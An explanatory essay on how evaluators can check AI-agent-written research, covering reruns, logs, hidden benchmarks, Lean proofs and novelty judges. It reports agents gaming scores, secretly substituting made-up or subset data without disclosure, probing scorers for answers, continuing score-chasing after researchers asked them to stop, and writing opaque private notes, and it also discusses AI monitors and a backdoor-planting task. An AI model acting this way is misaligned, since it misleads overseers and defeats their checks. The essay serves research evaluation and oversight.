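Tracing every claim in a long paper may take days, so an evaluator might check a random sample. Suppose a paper has 40 claims, of which four are false, and she checks ten. She misses all four only if every one of them is among the 30 claims she leaves out, and the chance of that is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) ≈ 0.30.

She therefore has a 70% chance of catching at least one false claim if she recognises every false claim she checks, and a 42% chance if she recognises only half of them.

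| Claims checked, out of 40 | Chance of catching at least one, if she recognises every false claim | The same, if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 23% |
| 10 | 70% | 42% |
| 20 | 95% | 69% |
| 40 | 100% | 94% |

If four of 40 claims are false, an evaluator who recognises only half of the false claims she checks has to check 20 claims to do about as well as a perfect evaluator who checks ten. This assumes that she has an independent 50% chance of recognising each false claim. If all four are false for the same reason, and she doesn't know enough to see it, she could check all 40 claims and find none of the false ones.

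A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems. If nine of the 40 claims were false, a perfect checker would still find no errors in a random sample of ten about 5% of the time. A sample of that size also has only a one in four chance of including any particular claim. She should therefore check every claim that the paper's conclusion depends on and sample from the rest.

The evaluator can estimate what share of false claims she recognises by having a colleague plant some in a copy of the paper. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests AI auditors in a similar way. The researchers corrupt claims in agents' reports, then compare how well an auditor identifies them with and without the record of the research. If the evaluator finds five of ten planted errors, the last column of the table applies. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so even that column may be optimistic.

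### Rerunning the code

To rerun the analysis, a programmer installs the code on a clean machine, runs it on the raw data and compares the output with the paper. Starting from saved intermediate files is quicker but would carry over any mistake in the steps that produced them.

In a study of 35 laboratories, 936 agents carried out computational research on a shared platform between August and November 2026. People chose the broad topics and budgets, while the agents chose hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote 936 papers, with code and data attached. In the final week, one laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers reran experiments as well as reading the manuscripts. Times Higher Education quotes the study's finding that "executing code and data caught flaws missed by text-only AI review". Agents that worked from the text alone often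 overlooked errors in experimental code.

Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on the study, reports that when somebody checked serious criticisms by running the code and comparing the data, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. It is unclear whether this means the papers' conclusions or the reviewers', so either about half of the seriously criticised papers were wrong on their main point or about half of the serious criticisms were mistaken. In both cases, a rerun is useful to an evaluator who has a critical review, because it is about as likely to change the conclusion as to confirm it. The figure does not apply to all 936 papers, because the 156 cases had already attracted serious criticism.

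In the same study, according to the Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), two AI judges read 202 of the agents' papers alongside comparable human papers without knowing which were which. The agents' papers averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, compared with 7.00 for the human ones. But the judges apparently worked from the text, as the agent reviewers had when they missed errors in code, so the scores may mostly reflect how carefully the agents described their experiments. The study has not been peer reviewed, and the laboratories themselves reported how much people had helped.

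Human papers often fail reruns too. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a project in which AI agents tried to reproduce the main claims of papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. Some of the failures may be due to the agents' mistakes, missing files or too little computing power. A funder should therefore ask why a rerun failed before counting it against an agent's paper.

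A successful rerun can mislead, since a faulty program will usually repeat its mistake. A programmer can look for such faults without knowing the field by testing the program on a problem with a known answer. For example, the programmer can shuffle the labels in the data so there is nothing left to predict. If the program still reports high accuracy, it is getting information about the answers in some way the paper does not mention.

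### Data selection and discarded runs

Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah also used data with known limits when they tested two automated research systems for *The more you automate, the less you see*. They invented a task in which a program sorts sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so it could not have been in the systems' training data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score meant something was wrong.

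The AI Scientist v2, the version that wrote the papers submitted to the ICLR workshop, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. Luo and colleagues were looking for systems that trained on the test data, but found that in five of the 20 runs, the system had replaced the data it was given with a smaller subset or with made-up data. Its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, without disclosing it either time. A non-specialist can sometimes catch such substitutions by comparing the number of examples in the results file with the number in the original dataset.

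Both systems also chose what to report partly by looking at test scores. Machine learning researchers normally develop a method on one part of the data and use the test set only once, for the final measurement. If they try many versions on the test set and report the best, part of that version's score will be luck. To test for this, Luo and colleagues gave each system five of its own candidate projects, ranked from best to worst, and reversed their test scores while leaving the other scores alone. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's share rose from 1% to 10%. The finished paper would report one good test score and not mention the other four candidates.

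Luo and colleagues then tested how well an auditor could detect such faults. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would have been right half the time. They gave a language model instructions on what to look for, along with either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
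|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Use of test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only what did best on the test | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The paper alone was almost useless for checking whether the results were valid. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and a better one might learn more from the paper, but no auditor can find what the agent left out of it. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any AI-generated paper.

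Even with everything available, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. These false alarms matter more when faults are rare. If ten papers in a hundred had a fault, the auditor would, at the measured rates, flag about eight of those ten and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false. An evaluator can use such a tool to decide where to look, but she should not reject a paper just because the tool flagged it. The researchers also had to plant some of the faults by hand and alter the logs to match, and the auditor was told which fault to look for. Its accuracy on unfamiliar faults could well be lower.

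The evaluator should ask the developer for a list of the datasets the agent considered, a list of the runs it completed with their scores, and the rule it used to choose the ones it reported. A specialist will still have to judge whether the chosen datasets suit the question.

### New seeds and new data

Many programs make random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its training examples. A seed is the number that fixes these choices, and changing it usually changes the result a little. If an agent runs one method with 20 seeds and reports only the best score, that score will on average be nearly two standard deviations above the method's mean, assuming scores follow a bell curve. An easy remedy is for the evaluator to pick several seeds and have a programmer run the method with each, then report every result and the average.

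Rerunning the work with new seeds will not reveal a fault in the data, because every run uses the same data. Repeating the work on other data can, but somebody has to know whether those data are really new. As the Kosmos example showed, near-identical datasets can look independent to anyone outside the field. An evaluator can at least ask who collected each dataset, when and from whom, and check whether the files share entries.

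### Reading the logs

Reruns show what a method does, but not why an agent chose it or what the agent was trying to achieve. The logs may show both, but they take a long time to analyse. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs from their two case studies, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Few evaluators can spend that long on each paper.

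An easier first step is to read the summaries and notes that agents write as they work. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes four incidents in which agents exploited a flaw in how their work was scored. In two of them, the agents described the exploit in their reports before the person running the system noticed it in the scores, but the notes contained no such early warning in the other two. Agents in the same project also reported faults in the tests, including two identical benchmark files.

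In August 2026 Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three runs that its researchers had misjudged or struggled to follow. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on one task, usually for about 16 hours. They made a couple of hundred submissions, and after each one a scoreboard showed how it had done on a hidden test. The researchers had trouble judging a run's quality from its score or their own impressions, so they added "check-ins". They copy an agent's conversation partway through and question the copy about its goals while the original carries on. A second model then scores, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's aims and behaviour match what the researchers wanted.

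In one run, the agents had to teach a model sets of made-up associations without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had stopped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had begun optimising directly for the hidden test. A third had decided that the test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping for a lucky score. The team considered these offences minor and did not think they had spoiled the run, but the researcher had noticed none of them.

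The opposite mistake happened in a run where agents had to gather evidence that people in AI safety were adopting Claude's opinions. A language model scored the resulting essay. The agents worked out that the scoring was noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, so the essay had hardly changed after about 150 submissions. They carried on even when the researchers asked them to stop and do proper research. In a repeat of the run, the researcher dismissed the whole run, but the check-ins showed periods of real work. One agent, restarted without its earlier conversation, began to collect and analyse posts from a research forum, but went back to chasing a higher score after it lost first place on the scoreboard.

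In the remaining run, agents had to hide a trigger in a model so that later training would not remove it. They reached the top of the scale almost immediately, so they devised harder tests and used them to improve their methods. The team rated this run as by far the most successful of the three. But as it went on, the agents began describing their work in strings of private abbreviations, and the researchers found it hard to tell what they were doing. The same thing happened in the team's other runs. An outsider who receives notes like these can ask the agent for a plain-language version, but the agent may leave something out, so somebody has to check that version against the code.

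Check-ins cannot settle whether an agent has behaved well, because the agent can lie and the model that scores its answers can make mistakes. A question may also give away what the questioner suspects, as when an agent is asked whether it would act differently without competition. The record of what the agent submitted is better evidence, and it is most useful to examine the moments when its answers and submissions don't match.

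The Arcadia team also suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. An evaluator can guard against this by writing her questions before she sees the results, or by giving the logs to someone who does not know her opinion of the paper.

### Replacing judgement with a score

One way to avoid slow log reading and unreliable first impressions is to give agents only tasks that a computer can score. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has tried this with research on AI safety. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents working on how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than they are. Each method is scored by the share of the performance gap it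 closes. A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23 on a test of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. Nine Claude agents scored 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Nobody had to judge whether the agents' ideas were sensible, because the score came from test examples whose answers the agents did not have.

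The agents found ways to get at the answers anyway. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed a single prediction and checked whether the score went up, which told them the correct answer for that example. Others tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. On mathematics problems, agents discovered that the most common answer was often right. On a programming task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, which gave them the correct labels but did not show how a weak model can supervise a strong one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

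Hidden tests do not remove this problem. The researchers had included harder test questions from other sources, a standard way to expose methods that rely on quirks of the original data. Some shortcuts in mathematics and programming still passed because the new questions had the same quirks. The researchers therefore took two methods that agents had developed on the chat data and tried them on mathematics and programming, allowing changes only to the settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the team tried one of the leading methods on a larger Claude model with Anthropic's production equipment, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they implemented it poorly. Even so, a funder who had seen only the 0.97 result would have expected a much larger gain.

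A later project took more precautions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. Their score was the geometric mean of the gains, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only some of them. Gains of 60%, 60% and 0%, for example, have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero.

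Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, without results. The system then froze the text so the agent could not change it later. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially. The agents never saw the test examples. The researchers also used one more benchmark, which the agents' instructions did not mention and whose data the agents could not access.

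On that hidden benchmark, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues then used the benchmark to choose which leading method to test further. Because it could no longer serve as an independent test, they ran the final test with Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods reduced bad behaviour in nearly every comparison. When agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their methods did not generalise.

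The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but this comparison favors the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues give these reasons for not treating it as a direct comparison.

Chen and colleagues also had a model read the record of all 1,601 attempts, and it confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its scoreboard, and none became a reported method. The true number could be higher, because the agents and their monitors were the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and may share blind spots. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

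The precautions make it more credible that the models really improved on the behaviours the benchmarks measure. They cannot show that the benchmarks capture what people mean by deception. Nor can they show that the training left other abilities unharmed, since the researchers tested only general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. In Arcadia's most successful run, the score had stopped being useful. A non-specialist can verify that a test was hidden and that the agent did not choose it, but for most research questions she needs a specialist to judge whether a good score would answer them.

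### What a formal proof certifies

Mathematics has a stricter automatic check than any benchmark. A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement of the theorem and a proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of the proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic assumptions. If the kernel accepts the file, the statement follows from those assumptions, barring a fault in the kernel or the computer. This holds even if the proof is thousands of lines long and unreadable, and regardless of who or what wrote it.

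A programmer can check this part without understanding the mathematics. She runs the file through her own copy of Lean and looks for two loopholes. Authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean prints a warning but still runs the rest of the file. They can also add their own assumptions, including the statement they are supposed to prove. A single command lists every assumption a theorem depends on, and any beyond Lean's few standard ones need an explanation.

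The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Someone might formalize it as follows: for every number *N* there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both larger than *N*, with (*p* − *q*)² ≤ 4. That is correct in ordinary arithmetic. But Lean's counting numbers don't include negatives, so Lean treats a smaller number minus a larger one as zero. Any two different primes above *N* then satisfy the condition if *p* is the smaller one. The formal statement therefore follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which mathematicians have known for over two thousand years. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but the conjecture would still be unsolved.

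An agent under pressure to produce an accepted proof can end up proving a slightly wrong version of the intended theorem without meaning to deceive anyone, because the wrong version may be easier to prove. Definitions can hide the same kind of error. If the formal definition of a property is so strict that no object satisfies it, a theorem about all objects with that property is trivially true.

The Lean certificates among OpenAI's October manuscripts could therefore show that the proofs were correct, but not that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking that match is a much smaller job than reading the proofs, because a reader needs to examine only the statement and the definitions it uses. It takes someone who knows the problem and someone who knows Lean, who may be the same person. The Lean expert can, for example, translate the formal statement back into plain English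 without seeing the manuscript, and the mathematician can then judge whether the result is the original problem. They can also test small cases, such as whether the formal condition holds for 7 and 23, which are not twin primes.

If the programme officer's manuscript has a complete certificate, she might need a programmer for an hour and a mathematician for an afternoon. A mathematician has to read the proof in each of the more than 400 manuscripts that came without one. If a certificate covers only part of an argument, the mathematician must still check the remaining steps and how the parts fit together.

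## Judging novelty and significance

With a Lean certificate, a mathematician may need only an afternoon to settle whether a theorem is true. But somebody may have proved the same theorem years ago under another name, or it may interest nobody. An evaluator can't settle either point from the code, data and logs that help to check validity, because both depend on other people's work and plans. Much of the relevant knowledge is tacit. People in a field may know that two groups tried a method and gave up, that a rival's draft is circulating, or that everyone is tired of the question. Novelty is easier for an outsider to judge than significance, because at least part of the answer is in print.

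### Searching by mechanism

One AI-written proposal for measuring a language model's uncertainty relied on a "resonance graph". Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, report that the method matched one in a 2023 paper step by step. The earlier paper called the same object a weighted adjacency matrix, which is a table of how strongly each pair of items is linked. A search for the proposal's title or special terms would probably have missed that paper. It is safer to search for a description of what the method takes in, what it does and what comes out.

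1. Split the contribution into separate claims about the problem, the method, the data or tools, and the result.
2. Rewrite each claim without any term the paper invented. "Build a resonance graph" becomes "record how strongly each pair of items is linked".
3. Ask a language model, or someone in a neighbouring field, what other researchers call that operation, and search for each name.
4. Read the methods sections of the closest papers, match their steps with the new paper's, and look through the papers they cite and the papers that cite them.
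5. Send the closest match to its authors and ask whether they recognise their own method.

Gupta and Pruthi used the last step to check their own results. They asked 13 researchers in natural language processing to examine 50 AI-written documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals on the researchers' own specialties, ten were papers by the original AI Scientist, and four were examples published with *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. Gupta and Pruthi told the researchers to assume that each document was plagiarised and look for its source. The researchers scored a document 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if it took a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit.

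Eighteen of the 50 documents scored 4 or 5. The earlier papers' authors confirmed the borrowing in 12 cases, or 24% of the 50, and Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors in the remaining six. In four other cases, authors lowered the specialist's score by two points or more, so they were not simply claiming every idea they were shown.

The resonance proposal was one of the four published examples. Specialists had reviewed it in the earlier study without noticing its source, probably because they were rating its novelty and feasibility, not looking for a precedent. A funder who hires a specialist should therefore ask which existing paper the work most resembles, because she will learn more from the answer than from a novelty score out of ten.

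People who expect plagiarism may overestimate it, which is one reason to prefer the confirmed figure. The study also included no human-written proposals, so it can't show that AI systems borrow more than people do. The new proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer systems may behave differently.

Automated searches did badly in the same study. Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Two language models each recognised about 89% of the copies when shown a disguised proposal next to its source. When they had to find the source with an academic search engine, one caught only 51% and the other 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an AI search tool for scientific papers, caught none of the 36 they were given. The main difficulty was finding the right paper, which a specialist can often do from memory.

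A search can settle the question of novelty only by finding a precedent. If it finds none, one may still exist that uses different words or was never published.

### Earlier work that nobody has published

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA next to one of these genes and the gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named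 the new system ART and said its scientists had only given the initial instructions and done the laboratory experiments.

*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers them. His group had not published its findings, but for three years it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system with Claude. He also said that his group had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment a year before Anthropic's agents did, and had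 told Claude what it found. The newspaper reviewed messages and figures that seemed to show Claude's extensive involvement in his research.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team could not see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the company also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed to have discovered the pattern of repeating DNA beside the enzyme. Mestre says his group found that pattern too, more than a year earlier.

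Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. In a CNN report carried as Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he suggests that either information about his work somehow reached the model in training, or people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. He thinks the second is more plausible. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and experts. NDTV reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's unpublished research. Mestre allows that the overlap may be a coincidence, since people in the field do similar things.

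The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The system could have been missing from the literature, as Anthropic says, and still have been familiar to specialists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that he and others had been discussing it with Mestre for years. Even a perfect literature search could have missed those discussions, which a phone call to Shipman would have revealed. The patent filing might have led a searcher to the enzyme, but it is unclear from the press reports whether the filing describes the repeating DNA.

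An outsider cannot tell whether the agents worked out the pattern for themselves. She would need their instructions, their logs and a record of what the model had been trained on, and Anthropic's report did not include the precise instructions. The question matters to a funder who wants to know whether the agents could do the same in another field, but less to one who only wants to know whether the system is new.

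For important claims, an evaluator can ask two or three people in the field whether they have heard of anything similar. But asking tells potential competitors about the idea, and some may exaggerate how much they already knew. If someone says they had the idea first, she can ask to see a dated draft, notebook or message.

### AI judges and specialists

Few evaluators can consult specialists about every proposal, and many AI research systems use language models to decide which ideas are new. The largest comparison with specialists' judgement is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The team invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. The AI models had been given the background and the puzzle each paper addressed, but not its hypotheses. The team received 25,139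 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Each set covered an idea's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to adopt it.

Three language models then rated ideas on the same scale. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality, so a model's ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings (the square of the correlation). The models scored nearly every idea somewhat above the middle of the scale.

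Part of the gap is due to noise in the scientists' own ratings, which no judge could predict. Bao and colleagues also tested whether a wider range of AI judges could pick the more novel of two ideas rated by the same scientist.

| Judge | How often it agreed |
|---|---|
| Language model with web search, on novelty | 43% |
| Best of three leading models trained to predict people's preferences, on novelty | 49% |
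| One conference reviewer with another, on which of two papers is better | 61% |
| Model trained on the scientists' ratings, on novelty in social science | 64% |
| The same kind of model, on novelty in biology | 69% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The trained models were fairly small, so general-purpose models may do badly because they lack examples of specialists' judgement. A model can learn some of that judgement. The comparison with conference reviewers is rough because they judged whole papers, not just their novelty. The models that rated ideas were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

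AI judges may also favour AI-written work. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers. They gave models the earlier work behind these papers and had them write five questions for each case. AI judges rated the models' questions as more novel than the papers' questions, and favoured them even more strongly when comparing the two side by side. Human experts preferred the papers' questions.

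The scoring gave the models an advantage because it compared the best of a model's five questions with a single question by the authors. If all six were equally good and the scores were random, with no ties, one of the model's questions would win five times out of six. The authors' questions had an advantage too, since they came from published, well-cited papers and were reconstructed with the answers in view. But the experts also explained their preference by saying that many of the models' questions were narrow or stayed too close to one earlier paper. When AI judges scored narrowness directly, their scores came closer to the experts' views on which questions were non-obvious. An evaluator may therefore get a more useful answer by asking an AI judge whether a question would matter beyond one dataset than by asking whether it is novel.

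She should also check what a reported novelty score measures. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, define originality as rarity among one model's own proposals. If *g* of *n* proposals express the same idea, each receives a score of

1 − log *g* / log *n*.

With Xu and colleagues' 112 proposals, an idea that appears once gets an originality score of 1, and an idea that appears ten times scores 0.51. A textbook method would also score 1 if the model suggested it only once. They state that they are not measuring novelty relative to the literature, but a reader who saw only the word "originality" could easily think they were.

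Human ratings can have a similar problem. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), six experts rated one proposal from each of five AI systems, and the two highest-rated proposals averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty. Nobody searched for earlier versions of the ideas, so the scores measure how original the proposals seemed to the experts. The resonance graph had also seemed original to its reviewers.

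### Novelty checks that reject too much

A novelty check should reject copied ideas without also rejecting new ones. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the novelty checks that AI research systems use for both errors. They had a model disguise 95 recent papers in four ways each, producing 380 proposals. Each check received a proposal and a list of up to 20 earlier papers that included the original. The team then removed the original from the list, so that there was no longer a reason to reject the proposal. They also used 400 AI-generated ideas that had no precedent on the list but included at least one contribution that researchers later published.

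| Novelty check | Copies rejected, of 380 | Rejected after the original was removed, of 380 | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own check | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Suppose 24 of 100 proposals are copies, as in Gupta and Pruthi's confirmed cases. At these rates, the first AI Scientist's check would reject all 24, along with about 39 of the 76 original ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong. A developer who reports only the share of copies that a check catches leaves out the original proposals it wrongly rejects.

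Such checks can vary widely in how much they reject. Si and colleagues' filter discarded only about 1% of proposals when Gupta and Pruthi used it in generating theirs, but it rejected nearly everything in Liu and colleagues' test. Liu and colleagues ran it with a newer model and gave it a prepared list of closely related papers, and either change could explain the difference. A check's past results may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave after an update.

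ClaimNov does better partly because it splits a proposal into claims and compares each with earlier work before judging the whole. Reviewers treat human papers similarly. Liu and colleagues collected 160 ICLR submissions for which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper already established one of the contributions. The conference still accepted 62. A paper can contain a known idea and still be worthwhile, so an evaluator should ask which claims are new and whether those are the ones that matter.

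She should expect worse results in practice, because the original was always on a short list, so the checks did not have to find it. Even then, only 21% of ClaimNov's top matches in the 160 cases were the paper the reviewer had named. The tests covered only AI research, and the same model wrote the disguises and judged them. An AI model also decided which ideas researchers had later published.

### What agreement between two judges means

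The percentage of cases on which two AI judges agree can mislead an evaluator who treats agreement as a reason to trust the result. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gives an example. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed a total of 415 small follow-up experiments. Two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also judged novelty. They searched for earlier work and labelled each experiment as distinct, a close variant of existing work or equivalent to it. Claude labelled 387 experiments distinct and GPT labelled 298.

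Kanke reports their agreement as a kappa of 0.27. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the judges agreed and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if their labels were unrelated. Claude called 93.3% of the experiments distinct and GPT called 71.8% distinct. By chance alone, both would say "distinct" 67.0% of the time and "close variant" 1.9% of the time, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is about 68.8%. If Kanke used the ordinary, unweighted form of kappa, a value of 0.27 corresponds to raw agreement of about 77%.

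Two judges that labelled experiments at random, with the same frequencies, would have agreed on 69% of them, so an agreement rate of 77% is less impressive than it sounds. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, but a low kappa can also mislead. Readers can use the label counts and the kappa to reconstruct roughly where the judges disagreed.

| | GPT: distinct | GPT: close variant or equivalent | Total |
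|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: distinct | about 295 | about 92 | 387 |
| Claude: close variant | about 3 | about 25 | 28 |
| Total | 298 | 117 | 415 |

GPT also found close earlier work for nearly all of the 28 experiments that Claude flagged. Most of the disagreement comes from roughly 92 other experiments that only GPT flagged. Because GPT flagged so many more, kappa could not have exceeded 0.31 even if GPT had flagged all 28. The judges seem to differ mainly in how strict they are or how thoroughly they search.

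One judge labeled 93% of the experiments as new, and the other labeled 72% as new. No specialist had checked either judge's labels, so we can't tell from these figures which one was right. An evaluator with two such judges could accept that an experiment probably has a precedent when both flag it, and read the cited papers herself when only one does.

### New but not important

An experiment correctly labeled "distinct" may still be an obvious one that nobody has run yet. Kanke tested for this by asking each of the six models to list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the original paper. Of the 415 proposed experiments, 44% matched an item on one of these lists. Most of the matches still counted as new, because the original papers were only weeks old.

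A non-specialist can use the same test. She gives a model the earlier paper that a proposal builds on, without the proposal, and asks for ten next steps. If the proposal's idea is among them, that is some evidence that it is obvious. An idea that is missing from the list may be inventive or just odd. The test shows only what is obvious to models, which may differ from what is obvious to specialists.

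Three AI auditors judged which of Kanke's experiments were sound and valuable. Of the experiments that passed, 194 also counted as new because neither novelty judge had found close earlier work. A later AI review found that only 73 of these 194 went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. The agents were not much help in choosing among their own ideas. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well as using its choice. These judgements of value all came from models, so they need the same caution as AI judgements of novelty.

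The enzyme announcement shows how much outsiders and specialists can differ on a result's significance. Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards, Scripps News reports, although Anthropic had not shown what the system does or that it can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the finding "genuinely intriguing", but Anthropic chose that remark for its own press release. An outsider will usually learn more by asking specialists what a result would let them do that they cannot do now than from their praise.

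### Ideas rated before and after somebody tries them

Two studies by Si and colleagues suggest that specialists can also be wrong about an idea's promise. In the first, the source of the resonance proposal, specialists in language processing rated ideas from a language model and from human experts without carrying them out. According to Gupta and Pruthi's summary, they judged the model's ideas more novel than the human ones. In the second, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, researchers carried out ideas from the first study and reviewers rated the results. Kanke reports that the advantage of the model's ideas disappeared.

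Carrying out an idea does not change what others published before it. If reviewers rate its novelty differently once there are results, they were probably also rating something else, such as how surprising or exciting the idea sounded. Trying an idea can reveal problems that may be hard to see in a fluent proposal, such as a step that doesn't work, a tiny effect, or a simple existing method that does just as well.

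Random errors in the first ratings do not easily explain the change, because they should roughly cancel out when averaged over many ideas in each group. The AI-written proposals lost their advantage as a group, which suggests that something about them made them look better on paper than they turned out to be. Their early lead was a poor guide to the results, but this does not show that the model's ideas were worse than the human ones. Both studies also concern one field, and how well an idea turns out depends partly on who carries it out.

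A funder can treat a specialist's rating of a proposal as a forecast and pay for a small trial before committing to the full project. Suppose she has ten proposals, each costing $100,000, and two are worth funding. If she funds all ten, each worthwhile project costs her $500,000. Suppose a $10,000 trial would pass 80% of the good proposals and 40% of the poor ones. On average she would pay for ten trials and 4.8 full projects, of which 1.6 would be worthwhile, at about $360,000 each. Trials would lower the cost per worthwhile project as long as each trial cost less than $32,000. But they would also reject a fifth of the good proposals, which might include unusual ideas that need a long time to work.

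Trials are cheapest when an agent can run them on a computer. In Kanke's study, a single agent's five proposed experiments cost about $15 on average to design, run and rerun. A trial in biology may need months of laboratory work, so a funder in that field will have to rely more on the forecast.

### Waiting for other researchers

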